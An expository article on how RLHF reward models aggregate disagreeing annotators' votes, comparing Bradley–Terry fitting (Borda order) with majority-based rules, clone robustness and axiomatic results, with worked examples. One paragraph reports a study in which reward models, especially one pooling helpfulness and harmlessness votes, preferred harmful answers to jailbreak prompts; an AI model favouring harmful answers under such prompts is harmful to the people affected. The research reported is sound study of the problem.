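# Learning one ranking from annotators who disagree: pairwise aggregation and single reward models

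## From conflicting votes to one ranking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. People often disagree about which answer is better, though, and the training procedure needs one objective. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, has dealt with conflicting rankings since the eighteenth century, and researchers now use it to work out what a training pipeline does with annotators' votes.

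### Collecting the votes

The ranking comes from a large set of pairwise comparisons. Language models write two responses to a prompt, and an annotator, usually a paid worker, marks the better one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that annotators compare responses because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The judgment is only relative, so if both responses are wrong, the annotator still picks the less bad one. Many interfaces also have annotators rate how much better the preferred response is, on a scale of several steps, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary signal before training.

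*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such collection at the chip company NVIDIA. More than 6,400 annotators compared responses from 17 language models. Three to five annotators rated each pair on a six-step scale, from the first response being much better to the second being much better. For each pair, the team kept the three votes that agreed most, dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. About 40,000 pairs remained.

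Suppose five annotators compare a pair of responses. Three find one slightly better, and two find the other slightly better. The three agree perfectly, so the filter keeps their votes and drops the other two, and the pair looks unanimous in the dataset.

Such splits are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two earlier datasets. It found opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four annotators judged every pair, and on 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a predecessor of the NVIDIA dataset. Both figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

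### Vote shares, hard labels and soft labels

The vote share of one response against another is the fraction of annotators who prefer it. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ and $y'$,

$$p(x, y, y') = \Pr_i\,[\,y \succ_i y' \mid x\,],$$

where $i$ is an annotator drawn at random from the population and $y \succ_i y'$ means that this annotator prefers $y$. Nobody observes this number directly. What a dataset contains is the sample version, the empirical pairwise preference: of the $n$ people who judged the pair, the fraction who chose $y$.

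Three to five votes per pair give only a crude estimate of the population's vote share. If 60% of a large population prefers one response, a random panel of five will favor the other about 32% of the time. Larger panels are rare. The Community Alignment dataset, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), has over 233,000 comparisons collected in five countries, and at least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of its prompts. Many datasets have only one vote per pair, which is too few to show the vote share for that pair, although the votes on many similar pairs still average out to it.

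Developers can turn a split vote into either a hard label or a soft label for training. A hard label records only which response the majority preferred. A soft label records the vote share, which *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as the average of the annotators' votes, each counted as 1 or 0. A 3–2 split gives a soft label of 0.6 and a 5–0 vote gives a soft label of 1, while the hard label is 1 in both cases. Developers usually use hard labels when several people have judged a pair.

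### What a reward model is for

Counting votes can be enough in an election, because the list of candidates is fixed, voters can rank all of them, and the only goal is to pick a winner. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) contrast this with a language model, which can produce an unlimited number of responses to an unlimited number of prompts. Annotators see only a tiny sample of these responses, so their votes must yield something that can also judge responses nobody has voted on.

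A reward model is a learned function $r(x, y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, with higher meaning better. It is typically a language model whose final layer, which would predict the next word, is replaced by a layer that outputs the score. The hope is that responses with similar content get similar internal representations, so that votes on some responses help score others. Reward modelling relies heavily on this because a given response typically appears in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model.

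Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the same model before this stage, and the KL term measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the base model. At the optimum, the probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, so small differences in reward can change the probabilities a great deal. For example, if the base model gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta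 = 20$ the higher-scored one becomes about seven times as likely as the other. If the reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order, the language model therefore learns to strongly favour the wrong one.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from votes to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players:

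$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is the logistic function of the difference between the rewards of the two responses. This chance is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when $y$'s reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these chances, because the differences stay the same.

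Sun and colleagues explain that one way to derive the formula is to assume that every response has a single true score and that each annotator judges it with a personal bias. The difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses being compared is assumed to follow a logistic distribution. Disagreement is then random scatter around a score that is the same for everyone.

Training chooses the parameters $\theta$ of the reward model so as to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If $y^+$ is the response that the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the other, this means minimising the logistic loss

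$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-))}\Big).$$

A vote costs little when the preferred response already has a much higher reward (0.05 for a lead of 3), more when the two rewards are equal (0.69), and a lot when the order is wrong (3.05 for a deficit of 3). For a soft label $p$ and a reward gap $z$, the loss on a pair becomes

$$-\big[\,p \log \sigma(z) + (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(z))\,\big].$$

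Entering the annotators' votes one at a time gives the same result, because five separate votes on a pair add up to five times this amount.

The choice of label affects the size of the gap. For a single pair taken alone, the soft-label loss is lowest where $\sigma(z) = p$, so a 60% vote share gives a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it.

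### Five annotators, three responses

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a small example. Five annotators rank the colours red (R), green (G) and blue (B), which stand for three possible responses to one prompt. Two rank R over G over B, and the other three rank B over R over G.

All five put R above G, a vote share of 100%. The three who put B first give it a vote share of 60% over R and 60% over G.

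No set of Bradley–Terry rewards reproduces these three numbers. B's reward must exceed R's by 0.41 to match the 60% preference for B over R, and must exceed G's by the same amount to match the 60% preference for B over G. R and G would then have equal rewards, which implies an even split between them, but every annotator prefers R to G. Any reward function therefore misses at least one of the three numbers, and which ones it misses depends on the fitting rule.

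Two old voting rules, Borda and Copeland, offer different ways to turn conflicting votes into one ranking. The Borda score of a response is its average vote share against a randomly drawn rival. If every annotator ranks all the responses, counting the votes each response wins across its pairings gives the same order. With three responses, so does giving each annotator's last choice 0 points, the middle one 1 and the top one 2. The Copeland score is the number of rivals a response beats by majority, whatever the margin.

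| Response | Votes against R | Votes against G | Votes against B | Borda total | Borda score | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | – | 6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| G | 0 | – | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Borda totals rank the responses R, B, G, while pairwise majorities rank them B, R, G. B is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other response by majority. R leads on Borda totals because all five people prefer it to G, and nobody ranks it last. B wins both its contests by a single vote, and two of the five people rank it last. Someone who wants a broadly acceptable response has a reason to choose R, while someone who thinks three people should outvote two will choose B. Maura-Rivero and colleagues take the latter view and call the Borda result counterintuitive.

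The choice between vote shares (soft labels) and majority labels (hard labels), made in preprocessing, can decide which response ranks first. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to vote shares ranks responses by Borda score, given unlimited comparisons and a reward function that can take any values, while majority labels lead to the Copeland order. Under those conditions, soft labels put R first in this example and hard labels put B first, even though the five people's opinions are the same.

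The majorities in this example form an order, but majorities can also form a Condorcet cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even though each annotator's own ranking is consistent. Three annotators are enough to produce one. If the first ranks R over B over G, the second G over R over B, and the third B over G over R, then R beats B, B beats G and G beats R, each by two votes to one.

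### Five approaches and where they part

There are five main ways of dealing with votes like these.

- The standard approach fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, so that disagreement survives, if at all, as a smaller gap between two rewards.
- Majority-based methods look for a ranking that agrees with every pairwise majority whenever the majorities contain no cycle, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) constructs reward functions with this property.
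- Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep several reward functions and weight them so that the share preferring a given response matches the annotators' vote share.
- It is also possible to learn a separate reward model for each annotator and let these models vote on new responses, as in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026).
- Maura-Rivero and colleagues do without a score altogether and train the language model on the pairwise preferences themselves, which can leave it with a probability distribution over responses where no single one wins.

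These camps disagree on four points. The first is whether a dissenting vote is an error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists among the assumptions of standard RLHF that aggregation recovers a true signal when annotators disagree, and critics reply that some disagreement reflects a real difference in values. The second is whether a single ranking can fit the votes, which is impossible when they form a cycle. The third is how much pairwise votes can reveal, because when votes are anonymous, many different populations of annotators can produce the same vote shares. The fourth is whether to measure success by how often the result agrees with the majority or by how closely it reproduces the split.

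## One reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons

The standard approach pools all the votes and fits one Bradley–Terry reward model to them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes it as the usual design. Most alternatives need more votes, or more information about the people who cast them.

### The case for pooling the votes

Developers can mix votes from paid workers, users and purchased datasets without recording who cast each one. A vote from someone who judged a single pair is as usable as one from someone who judged thousands.

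They also need only one vote per pair, which matters because at most one person usually labels each comparison, as Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. On average, the loss on a randomly chosen annotator's vote equals the soft-label loss. Over a large dataset, single votes therefore move the rewards toward the same values as the true vote shares would, without anyone having to measure those shares. Estimating the vote share for a single pair to within ten percentage points takes about a hundred annotators, whose votes could instead cover a hundred different pairs.

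The resulting model can also score responses that nobody has voted on. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, reward models range from 350 million to about 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones usually generalise better. But generalising can also make a model misorder even a pair on which every annotator agrees, because all the scores depend on the same parameters.

Pooling can also give the right answer when people differ. A response's utility for a person is its value to that person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted rewards rank responses by average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response (plus a mild condition on its shape). These conditions seem plausible when annotators are all trying to judge the same thing,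 such as which of two summaries is more accurate. They are much less plausible for a joke that half the audience finds offensive, because opinions of that joke vary far more than opinions of a dull one.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda order

Even when those conditions fail, the fitted model ranks responses by Borda score. The equation behind this result is older than Bradley and Terry's paper. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the same model for rating chess players and applied it to the 1924 New York tournament, as *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026) recounts. His iterative procedure for finding the ratings is still the standard one, according to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022).

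According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley and Terry rediscovered Zermelo's equation in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, both times assuming that the model had generated the results. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues then brought this link to RLHF. They treat an annotator's identity as "hidden context", which affects the votes but is not an input to the reward model. People who rank sports teams also know a version of the theorem. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls it a "familiar result" that the fit reproduces the won–lost order when all pairs of teams meet equally often.

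The proof is short. Take one prompt with $m$ responses, assume unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs, and let each response have any reward at all. Write $r_i$ for the reward of response $i$ and $p_{ij}$ for its vote share against response $j$. The loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{i<j}\Big[\,p_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j) + (1-p_{ij})\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)\Big].$$

Start with the derivative. If a pair has reward gap $z$ and vote share $p$, the derivative of its loss with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z)-p$, the predicted share minus the actual one. The reward $r_i$ enters every pair that includes response $i$, so

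$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \sum_{j\neq i}\Big[\sigma(r_i-r_j)-p_{ij}\Big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every response, which gives

$$\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij} = \sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

The left side is the Borda score of response $i$ multiplied by $m-1$. So the fit can get individual pairs wrong, but it must reproduce each response's average vote share exactly. (The loss is convex, so any point where all the derivatives vanish is a minimum.)

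It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Add $\tfrac12$ to both sides. Since $\sigma(r_i-r_i)=\tfrac12$, the sum on the right now runs over all $m$ responses, including $i$ itself. Define

$$f(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sigma(t-r_j), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad (m-1)\,\mathrm{Borda}_i+\tfrac12 = f(r_i).$$

The function $f$ is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because each of its terms is. Therefore $r_i>r_k$ exactly when $\mathrm{Borda}_i>\mathrm{Borda}_k$.

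A response that wins every vote has no finite best reward, so theorists often add a small penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$, to the loss. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the observed average vote share of response $i$ then equals the predicted one plus $\lambda r_i$. This sum still rises with $r_i$, so ranking responses by reward still gives the same order as ranking them by average vote share. Assuming that votes are spread evenly across pairs is a bigger assumption than assuming finite rewards. If a language model supplies the responses and produces some of them more often than others, the frequent ones count for more in the other responses' averages.

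### The fit for the five annotators

In the example with responses R, G and B, two annotators rank R over G over B and three rank B over R over G. Only differences between rewards matter, so we can set G's reward to 0. Solving the equations gives R a reward of about 1.55 and B a reward of about 1.24.

| Comparison | Actual vote share | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| R over G | 100% | 82% |
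| B over G | 60% | 78% |
| R over B | 40% | 58% |

The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer R to B, but only 40% do. All three pairwise predictions are off by 18 percentage points. R's predicted share is 18 points too low against G and 18 points too high against B. The two errors cancel for each response, so its average predicted share is correct, as the theorem requires.

R's reward stays finite even though the vote for R over G was unanimous, because G got two votes against B and B got three against R.

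### From a small gap to a large shift in behaviour

The gap between R and B is only about 0.3, which might look like a reasonable way of recording a close contest. The next stage of training can turn it into a near-certainty, because the KL-penalised objective is highest for an exponential tilt of the base model:

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y')}.$$

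To see why, rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^\star$. For a given prompt it becomes

$$\tfrac1\beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL distance is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^\star$, so $\pi^\star$ is the optimum. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows the direction in which training moves $\pi$.

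The tilt multiplies the base model's ratio of R's probability to B's by $e^{\beta(r_R-r_B)}$. If the base model gives all three responses equally often, the outcome is as follows.

| $\beta$ | R | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 5 | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

At $\beta=10$ the trained model almost always gives a response that three of the five annotators would have swapped for B.

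The final probabilities also depend on the base model. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda order determines which responses gain most relative to the base model, and this order can differ from that of the final probabilities. If the base model produces B six times as often as R, B stays the more frequent answer until $\beta$ reaches about 6.

### Broad support or majority support

Maura-Rivero and colleagues think the Condorcet winner, B, should have won, and they also object to G's effect on the result. B leads by 0.41 if the annotators vote only on R and B. Adding G, which nobody ranks first and everybody ranks below R, puts R ahead by about 0.3. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a group's ordering of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two.

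One reply is that broad support is a legitimate aim. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda choice as a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to, and a company with millions of chatbot users with different tastes may well want that. A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how much the method lowers the scores of divisive options. The options are numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. Above 0.8, its utility is twice its number half of the time and zero the other half, depending on a hidden variable. Average utility therefore keeps rising all the way to 1, but the Borda score drops from about 0.9 to about 0.45 at 0.8, and the learned rewards closely followed the Borda score.

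Halpern and colleagues repeat the classic complaint that the Borda count favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A bland response is often fine for a medical question, but someone who asks for a poem has reason to want something more distinctive.

Maskin (2024) offers a more ambitious defence from economics in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. He argues that the independence condition is too strict because it discards evidence of how strongly people hold their preferences. His example has the same pattern as the votes on R, G and B. The two annotators who prefer R to B rank G between them, while the three who prefer B to R rank nothing between them. An observer with no prior reason to treat the options differently should expect a larger utility gap between two options when a person ranks a third between them.

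Suppose, for illustration, that each annotator's three utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. On average the top choice is then worth 0.75, the middle one 0.5 and the last one 0.25. The two R supporters each lose 0.5 if B wins, for a total of 1. The three B supporters each lose 0.25 if R wins, for a total of 0.75. By this measure R is the better choice, so G is relevant to the choice between R and B. Maskin weakens the independence condition so that the ordering of two options can also depend on how many options each person ranks between them. He proves that Borda is the only continuous rule that satisfies this weaker condition and a few mild ones, such as treating all voters alike.

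Still, rankings reveal little about how strong people's preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The minority who need the grant may depend on hearing about it. The majority's mild preference wins because votes don't record how much is at stake for each person. Under some assumptions, though, theorists can bound the average utility lost by choosing the Borda winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

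They also tested pooling on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The team trained reward models on each part and on the whole, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, the one trained on helpfulness for 52.4%, and the combined model for 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the combined model picked the more helpful response 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model. Pooling kept most of the helpfulness but lost a good part of the safety, so "broadly acceptable" is too generous a description of the result. When the team instead learned a range of utilities for each response and scored it by the low end of that range, the jailbreak figure fell to 13.4%.

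Inferring how strongly people feel from their rankings also rewards those who exaggerate. If the three B supporters in the example pretend to prefer G to R, the totals become 6 for B, 5 for G and 4 for R, and B wins. A paid annotator has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users rating a chatbot's answers might.

One defense of Borda is that it never ranks a Condorcet winner last, though it may not rank it first, as with B. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* defines a response's score as the sum of its majority margins, which gives the same order as the usual Borda count. These scores average zero over all responses, and a Condorcet winner has a positive margin against every rival, so its score is always above average.

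Xiao and colleagues defend standard practice differently. When each pair has a single vote, every recorded vote share is 0 or 1, and a Condorcet winner in the recorded data gets the highest reward. But that winner may not be the population's. Suppose a developer asks one random annotator about each pair in the example. R beats both rivals 40% of the time, B beats both 36% of the time, and the three votes form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. So using single votes doesn't remove the tendency to favour R.

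The dispute between Borda and majority rule is much older than language models. Donald Saari has defended Borda at length, and *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* responds in defense of majority rule. In the example, Maskin's argument for R is good if R, G and B are really different answers.

### Near-copies of a response

Often they are not. All five annotators rank G immediately below R, as they would if G were a slightly clumsier paraphrase of R. In that case, G's place between R and B is no evidence of how strongly anyone prefers R to B, and R leads only because the list includes a near-duplicate of it.

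Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to be rewordings of a few underlying answers, and that the number of versions of each answer in the dataset is largely due to chance in sampling. Because a Borda score averages over a response's rivals, the number of versions affects the result.

Adding paraphrases of B to the dataset can reverse the outcome of the example. Suppose we add three, and annotators split evenly between any two versions of B. R is now compared with G and four versions of B, so its average vote share falls from 70% to 52%. Each version of B averages 54%, which puts B in first place even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

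Procaccia and colleagues turn this into a formal requirement, robustness to approximate clones. If someone adds a response that is close enough to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same reward, and no other reward should move by more than a small amount. They prove that the standard fit fails this test. Their remedy is to weight each response by how unusual it is:

$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{i\neq j} w_i\,w_j\,p_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i r_i^2.$$

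The weight $w_i$ is the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearer to response $i$ than to any other response in the dataset. If the space is a unit square with responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its copy share the remaining 0.42. With these weights, the fitted rewards follow a weighted Borda score, in which a group of paraphrases counts for about as much as one response. If the four versions of B share the weight that B had alone, R returns to first place.

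The team tried this on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance got the highest average reward on the original dataset, but descriptions about art got the highest after the team added near-copies. With the weighted loss, adding near-copies hardly changed the averages. The test shows that the problem can occur, but the team designed it to produce the problem and say it doesn't establish how common the problem is in practice. Their theory also assumes many votes on every pair, while a generated response typically appears in only one pair. They suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single alternative.

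The guarantee also requires vote shares to change gradually as responses change. This requirement is reasonable if annotators pick almost at random between two near-identical texts, but it fails if they reliably notice which one is clumsier, as all five do when they rank R over G. If R and G are near-copies that each have a quarter of the total weight, and B has the other half, R's weighted score is 0.575 and B's is 0.55, so R stays ahead.

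Halpern and colleagues point out that the weights depend on how developers represent responses and measure the distance between them. Developers no longer have to find duplicates, but they must specify what counts as similar. The Paris test used the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Two recipes that differ only in the oven temperature would probably have nearly the same embedding, even if one of them burns the cake. The weighted loss would treat them as copies and discount the comparison between them, although that comparison matters most to the cook.

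## One ranking that follows pairwise majorities

Three of the five annotators in the example rank B first, yet the standard fit gives the highest reward to R. Some researchers consider this a defect and would choose an aggregation rule that prevents it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that fitting a Bradley–Terry model suits annotators making noisy guesses at the same truth. When people disagree because their values differ, there is no such truth to estimate. A developer should then decide which properties, called axioms in social choice theory, a fair collective ranking must have, and pick a rule that has them. Micha (2025), one of the team, restates the argument in a short paper with the same title.

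### Two requirements

Write $p_{ab}$ for the vote share of response $a$ against response $b$. Pareto optimality requires that

$$p_{ab}=1 \;\Rightarrow\; r(a)>r(b).$$

If every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response must get the higher reward. Ge and colleagues note that every standard voting method meets this requirement in ordinary elections.

Pairwise majority consistency is more demanding. If some ranking places $a$ above $b$ exactly when $p_{ab}>\tfrac12$, for every pair, then the rewards must put the responses in that order. At most one such ranking exists, because the majorities determine the order of every pair. If the majorities form a cycle, no such ranking exists and the axiom imposes no constraint.

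In the example, all five annotators prefer R to G, and the pairwise majorities give the order B, R, G. The standard fit's order R, B, G is Pareto optimal, but it violates pairwise majority consistency. It also violates a weaker axiom, majority consistency, which requires a response to come first if more than half of the annotators rank it first.

Almost nobody disputes Pareto optimality. Pairwise majority consistency is a choice of side, since anyone persuaded by Maskin's defence of Borda will reject it.

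### Copeland and Kemeny

The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many others they beat. If there are $m$ responses and the majorities contain no ties or cycles, the top response beats all $m-1$ others, the next beats $m-2$, and so on. The Copeland order is therefore the majority order.

Copeland is also Pareto optimal. Suppose everyone prefers $a$ to $b$. Anyone who prefers $b$ to a third response must also prefer $a$ to it, so $a$ beats every response that $b$ beats. Since $a$ also beats $b$, its score is higher by at least one.

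The Kemeny rule looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the annotators. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings, $d(\sigma,\sigma_i)$, is the number of pairs that they order differently. Kemeny chooses

$$\sigma^\star = \arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_i d(\sigma,\sigma_i),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is annotator $i$'s ranking. In the example, the order B, R, G disagrees with each of the two R supporters on two pairs and with the other three annotators on none, for a total of 4. The standard fit's order R, B, G has a total of 5, and R, G, B has 6. Kemeny therefore agrees with Copeland here, and it always chooses the majority order if there is one.

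Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, recount two arguments for the Kemeny rule. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that it is the only rule with a short list of desirable properties, including ranking any Condorcet winner first. It also gives the most likely central ranking under the Mallows model, which treats disagreement as error by assuming that each person's ranking is a noisy copy of a shared one.

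Its drawback is that it is hard to compute. When majorities form cycles, any ranking has to overrule some of them, and because the cycles overlap, it is difficult to find the set to overrule that gives the least total disagreement with the voters. Checking every ranking is impractical beyond small cases, since 10 responses have 3.6 million possible orders and 20 have about 2.4 quintillion. The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large instance. Copeland's method only requires counting wins, and according to Phung and Hamel, the total disagreement of its ranking is never more than four times the minimum.

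### Majority labels before the fit

Developers can get the Copeland order without changing the training method by replacing each vote share with a hard label, 1 if the response won the majority and 0 if it lost. The proof that the standard fit follows Borda scores shows that a response with a larger sum of vote shares gets a higher reward. With hard labels, that sum is the number of rivals the response beats. Xiao and colleagues call this variant Copeland RLHF and prove that it satisfies both axioms, provided that every annotator has a consistent ranking of all the responses and each response can have any reward.

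When the majorities form an order, no finite rewards minimise this loss, so the fit needs the small penalty from the previous section. With $\lambda=0.1$, the rewards in the example are about 1.76 for B, 0 for R and −1.76 for G.

These rewards put the responses in the majority order, but they are equally spaced, so a 3–2 vote counts as much as a 5–0 vote. The fitted model predicts that 85% of people prefer B to R and that 85% prefer R to G, when the actual vote shares are 60% and 100%. The next stage of training also amplifies the exaggerated gap between B and R. Even at $\beta=1$, it makes B almost six times as likely as R if the base model produces both equally often, although two of the five annotators prefer R.

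### When an ordinary reward model follows majorities

If every pair of responses has exactly one vote, relabelling changes nothing, because a single vote is its own majority label. Xiao and colleagues' guarantee for a recorded Condorcet winner therefore extends to the whole ranking, so the rewards satisfy pairwise majority consistency on the recorded votes, though not necessarily on the population's. As before, each response must be free to have any reward.

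However, the fit violates Pareto optimality. If each pair of three responses has a single vote and the votes form a cycle, all three responses get equal rewards, even though the vote on each pair is unanimous. This is a weak objection to the fit, because no ranking could satisfy all three votes.

Requiring a vote on every pair is also restrictive. Xiao and colleagues point out that OpenAI has had annotators rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields up to 36 comparisons. But if one person ranks all nine, the recorded "majority" order is that person's ranking.

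They call the agreement with majorities in practice "largely incidental", because it arises from the cost of asking a second annotator. If a developer starts collecting five votes per pair and enters each vote separately, the ranking returns to the Borda order. Better data would then make the reward model follow majorities less closely, unless the developer also changed the labels.

### Rewards that have to generalise

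So far each response could have any reward. Ge and colleagues study the simplest kind of reward model in which all the rewards depend on shared parameters. Each response $y$ has a fixed list of $d$ numbers, its feature vector $x_y$, which might be a pretrained language model's internal representation of the text. The reward is a weighted sum of these features,

$$r_\theta(y)=\langle\theta,x_y\rangle,$$

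and training chooses only the weights $\theta$.

Such a reward cannot produce every order. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* illustrates this with three responses whose only feature has values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from the highest value to the lowest, and a negative weight reverses that order. No weight produces any of the other four possible orders.

Suppose the feature is length, and R, G and B have lengths 0, 1 and 2 on some scale. The majority order B, R, G is unreachable because it puts R, not G, in the middle. Of the two reachable orders, R, G, B contradicts two 3–2 majorities, and B, G, R contradicts the unanimous preference for R over G.

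Which one the standard fit produces depends on the lengths. If B has length $b$ instead of 2, the slope of the loss per annotator at $\theta=0$ is

$$0.5\cdot 1-0.1\cdot b-0.1\cdot(b-1)=0.6-0.2b.$$

Each term is the distance of a vote share from an even split, multiplied by the difference in length between the two responses. Since the loss is convex, the best weight has the opposite sign to the slope. When $b$ is below 3, the fit ranks the responses R, G, B. When $b$ is above 3, it ranks them B, G, R, even though all five annotators prefer R to G. The votes are the same in both cases, but a longer B makes the two narrow majorities in its favour count for more.

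### How a unanimous preference gets reversed

Three of the annotators hold the order B, R, G, which no linear reward can express, and this could explain the failure. Ge and colleagues rule out that explanation by assuming that each annotator's ranking comes from some set of weights. They then consider every rule that minimises a sum of losses over the votes. The loss function must be lower somewhere than it is at zero, and it must be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. The logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model and the other common choices meet these conditions.

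Their theorem states that every such rule fails both axioms. For each loss function, there are responses and annotators for which the best linear fit reverses a unanimous preference and departs from a majority order that a linear reward could have produced. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes that the published proof uses a wrong value of $\theta$ at one point, but that the proof works once this value is corrected.

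The original counterexample has six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four are enough. In one such case, with numbers chosen for illustration, three annotators judge responses that differ in length and clarity. Two prefer longer responses but give clarity three times as much weight as length. The third cares only that responses are short.

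| Response | Length | Clarity | Value to each of the two | Value to the third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Z is slightly shorter and slightly clearer than Y, and all three annotators prefer it. The Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of about 0.34 and clarity a weight of about 0.19. Z would beat Y only if clarity had at least twice the weight of length, so Y gets the higher reward. The fit therefore violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because two of the three annotators rank the responses W, X, Z, Y, and weights of 1 for length and 3 for clarity would produce that order.

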